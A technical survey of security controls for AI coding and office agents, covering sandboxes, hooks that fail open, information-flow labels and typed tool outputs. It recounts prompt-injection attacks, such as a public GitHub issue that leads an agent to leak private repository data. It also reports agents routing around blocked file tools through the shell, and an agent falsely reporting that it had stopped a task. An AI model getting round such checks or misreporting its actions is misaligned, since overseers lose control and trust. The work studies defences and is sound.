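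Simpler agents need fewer controls. An assistant that cannot run code starts no child processes, so a hook or gateway for all its tools and a check on links and images cover all its outgoing actions. A coding agent with no messaging tools can rely mainly on a proxy and a sandbox around the whole agent, provided that a stranger could not use any approved site to collect data. That condition is hard to meet, and Anthropic warns that any setup with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

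### Where three coding agents check

Li and colleagues investigated where commercial products place their checks. They compiled 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as access control and process isolation, and looked for the counterpart of each in coding agents. They found 65 missing. They based most of these verdicts on documentation and source code, but also ran 13 experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms. They favoured cases where it was unclear from the documentation whether code or only prompt text enforced a boundary.

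Each run took place in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In the scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed what the harness blocks whatever a model decides. In the real-model runs, a model chose its own actions for the task, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times. They judged the outcome by inspecting the container because tool messages had proved unreliable. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

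The tests covered three permission modes: default, an intermediate mode for edits, and bypass, which removes approval. If something happens in five runs out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 57% at the 95% confidence level. All three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and ran without an interactive user, so the real-model results may not hold for Claude Code with one of Anthropic's own models, or for interactive sessions.

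In the experiment on file paths, the agent had to write a file outside its working folder. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write in every mode, including bypass, and detected attempts to reach the location through a symbolic link. The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed the write in bypass mode. In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI's operating-system sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt blocked it. But in bypass mode, a shell command could reach the forbidden location under all three products. The real-model runs showed that an agent may find this workaround without an attacker's help. Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it.

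The network experiment had a similar outcome. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host they contact, but in the scripted runs a shell command reached an internal host under all three products. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the host in five runs of five and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, so its runs don't show that a barrier worked. Li and colleagues don't break these results down by permission mode. Codex's default sandbox normally stops a command before it reaches the network, so its result is best read as a finding about bypass mode.

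Sub-agents had the same permissions as the agents that started them. In all 45 runs, covering all three products and all three modes, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder exactly when its parent could. An agent in the default mode therefore could not escape its limits by delegating. But a sub-agent that only summarises a web page does not need to write files, and if the page hijacks it, the attacker gains all the parent's permissions.

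In a related experiment, the researchers told Claude Code to stop a background task. It reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A monitor that relied on the harness's task list would miss a process that could still write files and make connections.

Li and colleagues also audited whether the main types of defence meet Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the prompt failed all three, as did methods that mark untrusted text for the model. Training a model to rank instructions by their source partly met the requirement on bypassing, but failed on tampering and verification. All the defences outside the model passed on bypassing and tampering, but only three also passed on verification: host sandboxes, formal policy enforcement, and rules in a dedicated constraint language.

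These grades describe types of mechanism and reveal little about any particular installation. The experiments on paths and networks showed that a check outside the model is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's test for verification requires that someone can check the policy in advance, which is milder than Anderson's requirement that the mechanism itself be small enough to analyse. A host sandbox relies on an ordinary operating system's kernel, which is far larger than GCOS III, a system Anderson considered impossible to analyse completely.

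### When the check itself breaks

Besides being in the right place, a reference monitor has to fail closed, meaning that a fault in the monitor blocks the action. If it fails open, a fault lets the action through, so an attacker can get past the monitor by making it crash or time out, without having to deceive it.

The audit rates hooks as impossible to bypass, but those in Claude Code fail open by default. According to Anthropic, the tool call normally proceeds if the hook's script is missing, crashes, prints an invalid answer or takes too long. The script blocks a call by ending with exit code 2. Exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, does not block by itself. If a developer mistypes the path to the script, the hook therefore blocks nothing, and the only sign is an error notice in the session.

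Since version 2.1.295, developers have been able to set a hook's onFailure option to "block", which makes all these faults stop the action. The option works for hooks that run a command or send a web request, but not for hooks that call a tool on an MCP server. If that server is disconnected, the action continues. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script missing on purpose and asking the agent to run a harmless command, which Claude Code refuses if the option is set correctly.

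If the option is unset, a hook can behave differently on different machines. On Windows without Git Bash, a program for running shell scripts, the hook can fail closed, meaning that its failure blocks the call. If the user then installs Git for Windows, even for an unrelated reason, the hook fails open and its failure no longer blocks the call.

The software that runs the checks can introduce the same fault. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a runtime that discards errors from hooks so that a faulty plugin cannot hold up outgoing messages. A check that reported danger by raising an error would let the message through. In Metere's design, a check blocks a message by returning an explicit decision to cancel, and if an enforcing check crashes, the program that runs it treats the crash as a cancellation.

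When a check that fails closed breaks, it stops legitimate work until someone repairs it. The stoppage also alerts people to the fault, much as Saltzer and Schroeder argued about systems that refuse access by default. The model-based approvers in Claude Code and Codex CLI already fail closed. Li and colleagues confirmed this by sending them empty and malformed replies, which the approvers retried for one to three minutes before refusing.

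### When a permitted program reveals a forbidden file

Even a check that covers every path and fails closed may lack the information to decide correctly. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, gives the example of a coding agent working on a fluid simulation program. The agent edits the code, compiles it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. The program needs some files that contain the research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. Some of these models are unpublished, and others are under licences that forbid sharing them. If the agent reads the files, their contents enter a transcript that leaves the machine.

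Roy wanted a rule that the compiler may read these files and the agent may not. The instruction file in the agent's prompt can state this rule in full, but none of the available controls can enforce it. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account and inside the same container, so the two reads look alike. The reads differ in their purpose and in where the data goes afterwards.

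Roy listed fifteen routes by which the contents could reach the agent and compared them with the permission rules and sandbox of his own installation, which uses Claude Code. Both controls covered two routes. The sandbox alone covered seven, mostly commands phrased so that the permission rules did not recognise the file or the program. The permission rules alone covered one, the built-in file-reading tool. Neither control covered the remaining five:

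- The build system runs a recipe that displays the file.
- The version-control system retrieves a stored copy.
- A tool server reads the file for the agent.
- A hook reads it.
- The compiler runs in a mode in which it prints source text.

The compiler route is the hardest to close because the build needs the compiler to read the file, and the agent can use the same permission to have the file printed. Roy classified the routes in one installation from its rules and the vendor's documentation. He saw only two of the fifteen routes refused in practice, and nobody else checked his judgements. The numbers would differ elsewhere, but the same difficulty arises wherever an agent can start a program that has to read confidential data and can then read the program's output.

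Longer lists of forbidden commands did not solve the problem. Over five weeks, Roy's list for the same two protected locations grew from 14 rules to 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but it fixed an omission that had let fifteen commands already on the list read the protected file, though not the protected folder. The rules also blocked harmless work. Over seven weeks the harness refused 64 requests, 54 of which were chains of several commands, because it refused an entire chain if any command in it was forbidden.

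A control in the operating system's kernel could distinguish between the programs. Type enforcement, an existing method, assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. An administrator could use it to let the compiler open the protected files and block every other program the agent starts from opening them. Roy could not install it because he does not control the host machine. It also would not be enough, because the agent could still run the compiler and read what it prints.

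An ordinary user can instead set up a broker, a trusted program under a separate account that holds the protected files and performs the build. The agent sends the broker only a revision of its own code, cannot alter the build recipe, and receives a filtered reply. Security then depends mainly on the filter. A reply that contains only a pass or fail result leaves out the error messages the agent needs to correct its work, but some of those messages quote lines from the protected files. The finished program also leaks a little, because it contains the numerical constants of the models. Roy considers a broker suitable when the protected files are stable and separate from the code that the agent edits.

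He did not adopt one for his own project. He accepts that error messages may reveal single lines, has left the compiler route open, and advises anyone with a similar arrangement to assume that protected content can leave through the build's output. A better gate would have to control which parts of a file may appear in the compiler's output. This requires information about where that output came from, which a rule about who may open the file does not provide.

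## Labelling data and carrying the labels forward

Roy could not stop the compiler from revealing a protected file because nothing recorded which file the printed text had come from. Information-flow control keeps that record. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an account of several prototypes that the company published in June 2026, divides the method into three steps:

- Every piece of data that enters the agent carries a label.
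- When the agent derives new data from old, the software computes a label for the new data from the labels of everything that went into it.
- Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with a rule and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

The policy engine is ordinary software and does not depend on the model's judgement. In Roy's build, the output of any command that had read the protected files would carry their label, and the gate could keep it out of the transcript. This would stop the files' contents from leaking through the compiler's output, but it would also block harmless error messages, because the label would cover all of that output and not just the lines that quote a file.

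### How labels combine

The simplest labels record whether data is trusted and whether it is public or private. A more informative scheme replaces "public or private" with a list of the people who may read the data.

When several inputs mix, the result takes the lowest integrity among them, so a single untrusted input makes it untrusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read every one of the inputs. If i stands for integrity and R for the set of permitted readers, data derived from two inputs has the label

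(min(i₁, i₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

The idea goes back to Denning's *A lattice model of secure information flow* (1976), which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites as one of the origins of security labels. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. FIDES, the research system behind Microsoft's prototypes, uses joins (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The order of the inputs doesn't affect a join, so the harness can keep one running label and update it whenever new data arrives, and the label never becomes less restrictive.

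A conventional program copies values from one variable to another, and software can follow each copy. But a language model reads its entire prompt at once, and nobody can reliably determine which parts affected the answer. FIDES therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read, as if all of it had affected the answer.

### An inbox and a repository

Microsoft's article gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. An email from Priya previews the quarterly sales, and Marco, who has also written, would like to know the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers

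{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the policy engine stops it from replying to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco in on the sales email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

The policy engine doesn't check whether the reply mentions sales, so it would also stop a reply about lunch. The same rule would stop a reply to Priya, because she isn't allowed to read Marco's email. An agent that reads the whole inbox first may therefore be unable to answer anyone without Alex's approval. Handling each email in a fresh context would avoid this.

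The other example is an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year before the article. A stranger opens an issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted as a comment. An agent working for someone with access to both repositories reads the issue, looks up the information and posts it publicly. With labels, reading the issue marks the agent's context as untrusted, and reading the private files marks it as private. The policy forbids an agent whose context is both from posting to a public channel, so the comment never appears. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without interruption.

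Meta's Rule of Two has much the same aim, but it requires the developer to decide before the session which of the three properties the agent will lack. With labels, the agent can start with all three, and the system restricts one only after the session has used the other two.

Labels can also improve the confirmation prompts that the policy engine shows people. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to what. Current prompts leave out these details.

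### Why the choice of call carries a label

Suppose a stranger files an issue claiming that a branch of the code is obsolete, and the agent responds by calling the tool that deletes branches. The agent takes the branch's name from the project's own list, which is trusted. A policy engine that checked only the call's arguments would find nothing untrusted, even though the stranger caused the deletion.

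FIDES therefore puts a label on the call as well as on each argument. In the basic version, the model chooses the call after reading the conversation, so the call inherits the label of the whole conversation. The deletion is then untrusted, and the policy engine can refuse it. Costa and colleagues propose allowing a tool call with significant consequences only if both the call and its arguments are trusted. They also propose a confidentiality rule that lets data leave only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it. This rule alone does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits where a hijacked agent can send data.

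A call can have a different label from its arguments if the harness stores untrusted text in a variable that the model choosing the call does not read. The agent can then make a trusted call to send a message whose text comes from a web search, and a policy can allow this as long as the recipient is also trusted.

*SPA* (2026) extends the same reasoning to agents that write a plan as a small program before acting. If the plan loops over a list of emails, the list determines how many times the calls inside the loop run, so an attacker who can add emails to the list can cause more calls. *SPA* handles this with a program-counter label, which combines the labels of the conditions that led to the current step. Before checking a call, it joins this label to those of the call's arguments.

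Some information can still leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing such inferences would essentially require forbidding any publicly visible call after the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. They also don't address leaks through clues such as timing and the length of network packets.

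### Label creep

If the harness keeps one label for the whole context, reading a web page makes the context untrusted. The page stays in the prompt and the label cannot become less restrictive, so if the tenth call in a coding session of 50 tool calls reads a web page, the remaining 40 calls are untrusted too. Under a rule that only trusted calls may have significant consequences, the user would have to approve every later commit, message and deletion, even those unrelated to the page. This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep.

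An agent could reduce the problem by reordering its work. If it read the page at call 45, only five calls would be affected. Microsoft's article suggests telling the agent about labels and policies so that it can plan around them, but some tasks, such as fixing a bug that a stranger has reported, have to begin with untrusted text.

Developers can also divide a task among several agents, so that a label in one context doesn't immediately affect the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each. They distributed the calls among agents, marked some as sources of sensitive data, and measured the share of all calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran after their agent had received some. Agents passed on their labels with their messages, and nothing could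 remove a label.

Labels spread further when messages had to pass through intermediaries, because an agent that only relays a message also acquires its label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of sensitive calls by about five percentage points over an ideal arrangement, in which agents communicate directly whenever one needs another's result. Arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three points. Connecting every agent to every other did not raise it, but each connection is another channel to monitor, and a fully connected team has 10 connections with five agents and 190 with twenty.

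Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can perform nearly as well as a fully connected one with 70% fewer links. But the network they drew at that setting for five agents happened to have seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer than full connection. Their advice on assigning tools has firmer support. In every arrangement, sensitive labels spread less when they gave the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, as a company might do with a banking agent.

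No arrangement eliminated label creep. The simulation used no language model, and a sensitive label does not necessarily block a call, so the results are useful for comparing arrangements but not for predicting how many tasks a real product would fail. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, the deliberate release of data to people its label does not cover.

### How much data each label covers

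Label creep also depends on how much data shares a label. One label for the whole context is the easiest to maintain because the harness updates only one value. It is also the safest because the harness doesn't have to determine which part of the context influenced an action. But *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, rejects a single label per session as impractical for interactive work.

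*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system developed at Brown University that labels tools instead of individual data items. Each tool has one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for the confidentiality of where it writes, and each label is either "high" or "low". A gateway uses these labels to maintain a label for the session. The developer or administrator has to label every tool by hand, which is a modest task for one server but a large one for the whole ecosystem. Ntousakis cites a directory of more than 16,000 MCP servers. A talk listed by IBM Research proposes to infer such labels from an agent's source code, configuration and behaviour.

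Giving each tool a single label works poorly when a tool handles different kinds of data. GitHub's file-reading tool, for instance, opens both public and private repositories. Ntousakis considers having the tool return a label with each result, or having the developer split the tool into public and private versions.

SAMOS also has no separate label for integrity. In the GitHub attack, the public issue sets the session to "low", and the gateway blocks the agent when it tries to open the private repository. The attack fails, but the same rule would stop a developer's agent from opening the developer's private code after consulting public documentation. Ntousakis suggests starting a separate session with another agent for work at a different level.

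FIDES can attach a label to each field of a tool result. For an email, the harness could mark the time of arrival as trusted and the text as untrusted. Labelling each field takes more work. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that computes the results' labels from the arguments' labels, and write or choose a policy.

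CaMeL, a research system that runs the agent's plan in its own interpreter, labels every value in the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes each label as a set of sources and the components that may read the value. The drawback is that the interpreter must follow every operation.

Labels on individual database records can also be slow to compute. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, uses the example of an agent that enters tax deductions. US law allows only 50% of a business meal as a deduction, so to check an entry, the system must know whether it came from a meal receipt. Tracking which records contributed to each result can make a database query 100 to more than 1,000 times slower. DAPLab's software instead rewrites the query so that the database checks the rule while computing the answer. In one benchmark with a simple rule, this increased the query time from 100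 to 100.11 milliseconds. The method works because every operation in a query has a defined effect on the data, which is not true of a language model. DAPLab has not yet extended it to data that passes between tool calls or over several turns.

Finer labels help only while the items stay separate. Once a model has read a public item and a private item together, its answer could contain information from either. GitHub's server therefore gives each set of search results a single label, which is private if any of the repositories is private. According to the documentation, separate labels would risk the "unsafe declassification" of a public item that arrived with private data.

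*AgentKernel* labels each item in an agent's memory separately, based on which parts of the original sources support it. An attacker could write text that obscures the boundaries between these parts, which might give an item a label that is too permissive. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk to keep the system usable.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Labels are of little use if they disappear when data passes from a tool server to the agent. The Model Context Protocol's standard annotations describe a tool, not the data it returns. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. In March 2026 the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), listed five open proposals for further annotations. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would add trust and sensitivity annotations,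 but it was still a draft.

Microsoft's prototype carries labels in _meta, a field the protocol already provides for additional information. Servers add labels to the results they return, and the agent's software adds them to its tool calls. A label can apply to a whole message or to part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent calls a tool to announce the launch date of a new model in a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, but the text of the announcement is labelled trusted and readable by only two people. A rule attached to the messaging tool can then compare those two people with the channel's members.

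Existing clients continue to work with this approach because they ignore _meta entries they do not recognise. For the same reason, they do not enforce the labels. The protocol's blog recommends _meta for trying out an idea, but notes that protection in off-the-shelf clients would require a standard annotation.

If a server supplies no labels, the software in front of it can infer cautious ones. Microsoft suggests marking results as untrusted if the tool interacts with the outside world and as private if the tool requires a login. The protocol treats a tool without annotations as one that interacts with the outside world, so its results would count as untrusted. This is safe but contributes to label creep. *APPA* (2026) allows tools with and without labels to work together, but its guarantee covers only the labels that the system has established. A server can also supply false annotations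 or labels, a problem that a later section discusses.

GitHub's server has gone further than most. Users can turn on its labels with a setting in the server configuration, and GitHub publishes the rules behind them, which pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents. Version 1.0.5, released on 18 May 2026, had rules for four kinds of result: files, issues, searches and the user's own profile. By version 1.3.0, according to pkg.go.dev, there were 17. Some examples show how much the right label depends on knowing who can write or read each kind of data:

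| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | untrusted, because outsiders can contribute through pull requests | public |
| File in a private repository | trusted | private |
| Issue in a private repository | untrusted | private |
| Published release in a public repository | trusted | public |
| Draft release in a public repository | trusted | private |
| List of a public repository's collaborators | trusted | private |
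| Security alert for a public repository | untrusted, because it may quote an attacker's code | private |

Microsoft's article describes issues in private repositories as trusted, but GitHub's rules treat the text of every issue as something an attacker could control.

GitHub leaves it to other software to enforce these labels. The command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, can do so, but as of June 2026 this feature was experimental and users had to switch it on. It keeps one label for the whole context and applies policies to selected tools from GitHub's server. According to Microsoft's article, it did not yet cover the rest of that server's tools or support any other server. Developers who build their own agents can instead use Microsoft's Agent Framework, which includes FIDES to check the labels before a sensitive tool runs.

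### Estimating whether the text had any influence

In the 50-call session, the web page may have affected only two or three of the 40 calls that followed it. If software could identify those calls, the others would not need the untrusted label. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that tries to detect this influence by examining the log after the agent has finished.

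For every sensitive call, NeuroTaint collects the untrusted data that could have reached it, including notes from earlier sessions, and compares this data with the call's arguments. It first looks for a random marker that it added to the data when a tool returned it, and then for overlapping text. To detect paraphrases, it compares the meaning of the passages using a numerical similarity score with a threshold of 0.60. It also compares smaller pieces of the source, so that it can detect a single malicious sentence in a long page. If none of these comparisons finds a match, NeuroTaint gives another model a version of the history in which harmless text replaces the untrusted data, and uses it to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call.

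Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written for 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted data was meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint identified 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. FIDES, which they used for comparison, identified 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

The false alarms reflect a difference in purpose. FIDES treats untrusted data as influencing every later call, while the benchmark counts an alarm as an error if the data had no effect. The 92 misses are more surprising for such a cautious method. Forty of them come from four frameworks in which FIDES raised no alarms, which suggests a problem with how the researchers connected it. Other misses occurred because FIDES lost its labels when a session ended. A developer can correct this weakness by saving the label with each note in the agent's memory, as NeuroTaint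 does.

NeuroTaint missed 13 scenarios, or 6.5%. In ten of them, repeated paraphrasing or a delay had left too little resemblance to the source. That rate may be acceptable for an audit after the event. But if a gate relied on the same estimate to remove labels, attackers could keep rewording their text until the estimate fell below the threshold. Even if they learned nothing from their failures, attackers who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time, given a 6.5% chance on each. A single mistake could also affect many later calls, because anything the agent derived from the wrongly cleared data would count as trusted.

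The method that estimates influence therefore becomes a trusted component, and NeuroTaint's method includes a language model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has the same problem. Its design records who may receive each sensitive document and tracks which documents the agent has read, but a separate model then checks the proposed message against those documents. Such a system could let Alex's agent answer Marco about lunch, provided the model correctly classified the reply as revealing no sales figures.

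*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that express how much information an output contains about each source. A policy would then need a limit, and any output below it could leave. In other designs, estimates can only make labels stricter. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can provide evidence about untrusted data but cannot clear a label, and *Agent libOS* (2026) never removes a label merely because the model appears to have ignored the data.

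Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that uses an estimate without having to trust it as much. The method estimates which messages influenced the model's answer, then has the model write a new answer from only those messages. The new answer needs only those messages' labels. If the estimate is wrong, the model may lack something it needs and give a worse answer, but it cannot copy text from a message it did not receive.

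## Giving each outlet a type that limits what may leave through it

A typed sink gives the email tool a rule to compare with the labels on data. Without that rule, a label recording that only Alex and Priya may read the sales figures has no effect.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a sink, which is partly why "typed sink" is not a settled term for agents. Cai and colleagues count every tool call whose input can cause side effects, such as running code or changing a file. In *Agent libOS*, a sink is a particular recipient, so a message to three people has three sinks. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks where an agent's material comes from, treats individual fields as sinks, such as the command and environment settings of a shell tool.

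The word "type" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean a limit on a value's form, origin or destination. Suppose an agent sends meeting invitations with an agenda attached. Under a limit on form, the tool accepts a time slot from a fixed list and no other text. Under a limit on origin, the agenda must come unchanged from the company's document store, so the agent cannot attach one it wrote itself. Under a limit on destination, the invitation goes out only if every invitee may read the agenda. These limits catch different failures. The limit on destination would allow a forged agenda if every invitee could read it, and the limit on origin would allow an agenda from the store to go to someone who may not read it.

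### How browsers refuse plain strings

The closest precedent comes from web browsers, where some functions treat text as code. If a page inserts a visitor's comment through the `innerHTML` property, the browser interprets the comment as part of the page and may run a script hidden in it. Programmers usually guard against this attack, called cross-site scripting, by cleaning the text first. But a large site may insert text in hundreds of places, and an attacker needs only one where the programmer forgot to do this.

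W3C's draft standard *Trusted Types* (2022) proposes changing the functions themselves so that they accept only "non-spoofable, typed values in place of strings". MDN's reference page *Trusted Types API* explains the steps. The developer writes a policy containing a function that makes text safe, for example by removing scripts. The browser runs the text through this function and wraps the result in an object, with separate types for page content, script code and the address of a script. Once the site turns on enforcement, a dangerous function that receives a plain string raises an error instead of using it. The site can also list the policies its pages may create, which stops other code on the page from defining its own lax policy.

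The browser checks only that the text came out of a policy, and does not examine the text itself. Trusted Types supplies no policies, so a policy function that returned its input unchanged would pass the browser's check without providing any protection. However, a reviewer can inspect a few policies instead of every place where the site inserts text. This brings the trusted part closer to Anderson's requirement that it be small enough to analyse.

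Text can also reach a script indirectly. A program can create a harmless piece of ordinary text and then place it inside a script element. The function that creates the text does not check types, so the browser checks when the script is about to become executable. To make old code easier to convert, a developer can define a default policy that receives any remaining plain strings, but MDN recommends this only during the transition. Trusted Types has worked in the latest versions of the major browsers since February 2026.

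The browser's dangerous functions receive values from a program, whereas an agent's tools usually receive text that a model has just written. If the model copies a paper's title into a tool call, the harness receives only the model's string and cannot check whether the title was copied accurately or made up. To restrict a tool to values from particular sources, the agent needs a way to pass on a value without retyping it.

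### A bibliography limited to an approved database

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this by having the model write programs in Haskell, a strictly typed programming language. Its main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer gives the agent functions to search the database, fetch an entry and append an entry to the bibliography file.

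The fetching function returns a value of type Trusted Bib, and the appending function accepts only that type. A string does not have this type, even if it looks like a database entry. Only a constructor can turn raw text into a Trusted Bib, and the developer's library hides the constructor from the agent's program.

The agent could still try to write to the file directly with Haskell's standard library. But in Haskell, a program's type also shows which effects it can have, such as reading a file or using the network. The developer requires a program of type BibIO, which permits only the three library functions and computation without side effects. A program that calls the ordinary file-writing function does not have this type.

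The type-checker examines the program before any of it runs, so a program that breaks a rule makes no tool calls. The model receives the error message and tries again. A program that passes can sort the entries, filter them by conference or pick out the earliest. On a separate set of tasks, the system needed 0.13 retries per run on average and ran out of retries in seven of 2,688 runs.

Zhou and colleagues compared their typed agent with an ordinary one on 100 computer science topics, using the same model for both. They counted a citation as invented if its authors, year or identifier were wrong. The ordinary agent, which wrote citations from web search results and memory, invented 19 of its 1,002 citations, while the typed agent invented none of its 925. The design rules out invented citations as long as the database is correct. A simpler tool that fetched an entry and wrote it to the file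 in one step would also have prevented them, but the agent could not then have used code to compare entries before choosing. Neither approach ensures that the entries are relevant, so planted text could still steer the agent towards genuine papers that the user does not need.

The same technique can confine an agent to part of the file system. The file functions accept a Path type instead of a string. The agent starts with a Path for one folder and can derive from it only Paths to locations inside that folder. A runtime check follows symbolic links and rejects any that lead outside the folder.

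The types also apply to sub-agents. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, a sub-agent could write wherever its parent could. With typed outlets, a parent cannot loosen the limits but can tighten them, for example by requiring its sub-agent to return a number and have no side effects.

Zhou and colleagues also found that strict policies block a good deal of legitimate work. They tested label-based policies with four models on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with planted instructions. Without an attack, the models completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks with the policies off and 8 to 10 with them on. The models resisted all the benchmark's attacks even without policies, so the researchers simulated a complete hijacking, in which a sub-agent that read planted text received that text as its whole prompt. Depending on the model, 16% to 42% of these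 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies guarantee this result for every attack they cover.

### Declaring every recipient

*Agent libOS* controls destinations with a registry of sinks. Each entry gives a trust level, the most sensitive data the sink may receive, and the users or organisations whose data may go there. The model cannot change the registry, so describing a web address as trusted in a tool call does not make it trusted.

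If ℓ is the label on the data and s is the sink, the data may leave if

(clear(s, ℓ) or release) and integrity(ℓ) ≥ m

clear(s, ℓ) means that the registry entry for s covers the label ℓ. A release is a person's approval to send this exact data to this exact sink once. The lowest integrity that the operation accepts is m. A release does not affect the integrity condition, so a person can release confidential figures without letting untrusted text into an operation that requires trusted input.

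By default, a sink missing from the registry counts as untrusted and can receive only data of normal sensitivity. An agent with permission to send email can therefore still send ordinary data to an unregistered address, including a secret that nobody labelled as sensitive. An operator who wants to prevent this must also restrict the permission to send, which *Agent libOS* checks separately. Conversely, permission to use a code repository does not by itself authorise the agent to push secret data from it to a remote server.

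An operation must also declare all its actual recipients. If the agent emails a colleague and copies in a stranger, clearance for the colleague is not enough. Data passed to a sub-agent keeps its labels and the restrictions that come with them. Any change to the registry advances a counter, and the software checks the sink again immediately before sending, so a release approved under an earlier version of the registry is no longer valid. This addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about reusing old checks.

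In 33 scripted test tasks, the system carried out 119 effects, such as file changes and messages. None were unauthorised, and the system refused no legitimate ones. With a deliberately simple confirmation wrapper around the tools instead, 20 of 64 effects were unauthorised. Scripts replaced the model's choices, so the comparison tests whether the checks work as designed in those cases, not how often a real agent would cause unauthorised effects. *Agent libOS* does not claim to stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data it receives.

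### A policy for posting to a Teams channel

Microsoft has published a complete destination rule for its workplace chat program, Teams. A tool server can send such a rule to the agent's software along with the tool's description. The rule uses a read-only tool to look up the channel's members, then subtracts the people whom the message's label permits to read it:

missing = channel members − permitted readers

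If Alex and Priya may read the message and the channel contains Alex, Priya and Marco, the missing set is {Marco}. The rule then runs these tests in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the post.
2. If the missing set is empty, allow the post.
3. If the missing set contains zero or more people, ask the user.
4. Otherwise, deny the post.

The printed rule gives the following results:

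| Context | Message and channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | any message, any members | allow |
| untrusted | every member may read the message | allow |
| untrusted | one member may not read it | ask, giving that person's ID |
| untrusted | message labelled public | ask, giving every member's ID |

The rule does not automatically allow public messages, even though anyone may read public data. In Microsoft's sample tool call, the label "public" is a single word, while other labels have a list of readers. The rule is written in a policy language called Rego, where a loop over a word normally finds no readers, so everyone in the channel counts as missing. If the software raised an error instead, it still would not allow the post. A developer who wants public announcements to go out without a question has to add a case for them.

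The third test succeeds for any number of missing people, because that number can't be negative. Uncleared members therefore always lead to a question, and the rule can reach "deny" only if something goes wrong in evaluating the earlier tests. But if the lookup wrongly returned an empty list of members, nobody would be missing and the post would go out. A deployed version would need to check that the lookup had worked.

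In a trusted context, the rule allows the post regardless of who is in the channel. Microsoft wants to allow declassification only in a trusted context, so that a prompt injection cannot trigger it. But a model still decides what to post, and Microsoft also warns that a model's mistake can do anything a user's request can. Suppose Alex's agent has read only trusted documents, including the sales figures, and picks the wrong channel. The rule lets the agent post the figures where Marco can read them, without anyone's confirmation. A developer who wants to catch such mistakes could remove the first test, but then Alex would have to confirm every deliberate decision to share something more widely.

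Writing a rule like this for every tool takes time. For tools without one, Microsoft suggests using the Model Context Protocol's existing annotations. The gate could always allow read-only tools that have no contact with the outside world. It could allow read-only tools that do, such as web search, only when all their arguments are public. It could require a person to review every call to a tool marked as destructive. These defaults are easy to apply, but they cannot distinguish between recipients as the Teams rule does.

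### Links that the agent fetches on its own

The recipient of a web request is whoever runs the server, and there is no list of members to look up. The address can itself contain private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that restricting the agent to well-known sites is not enough, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, which could train people to dismiss the warnings.

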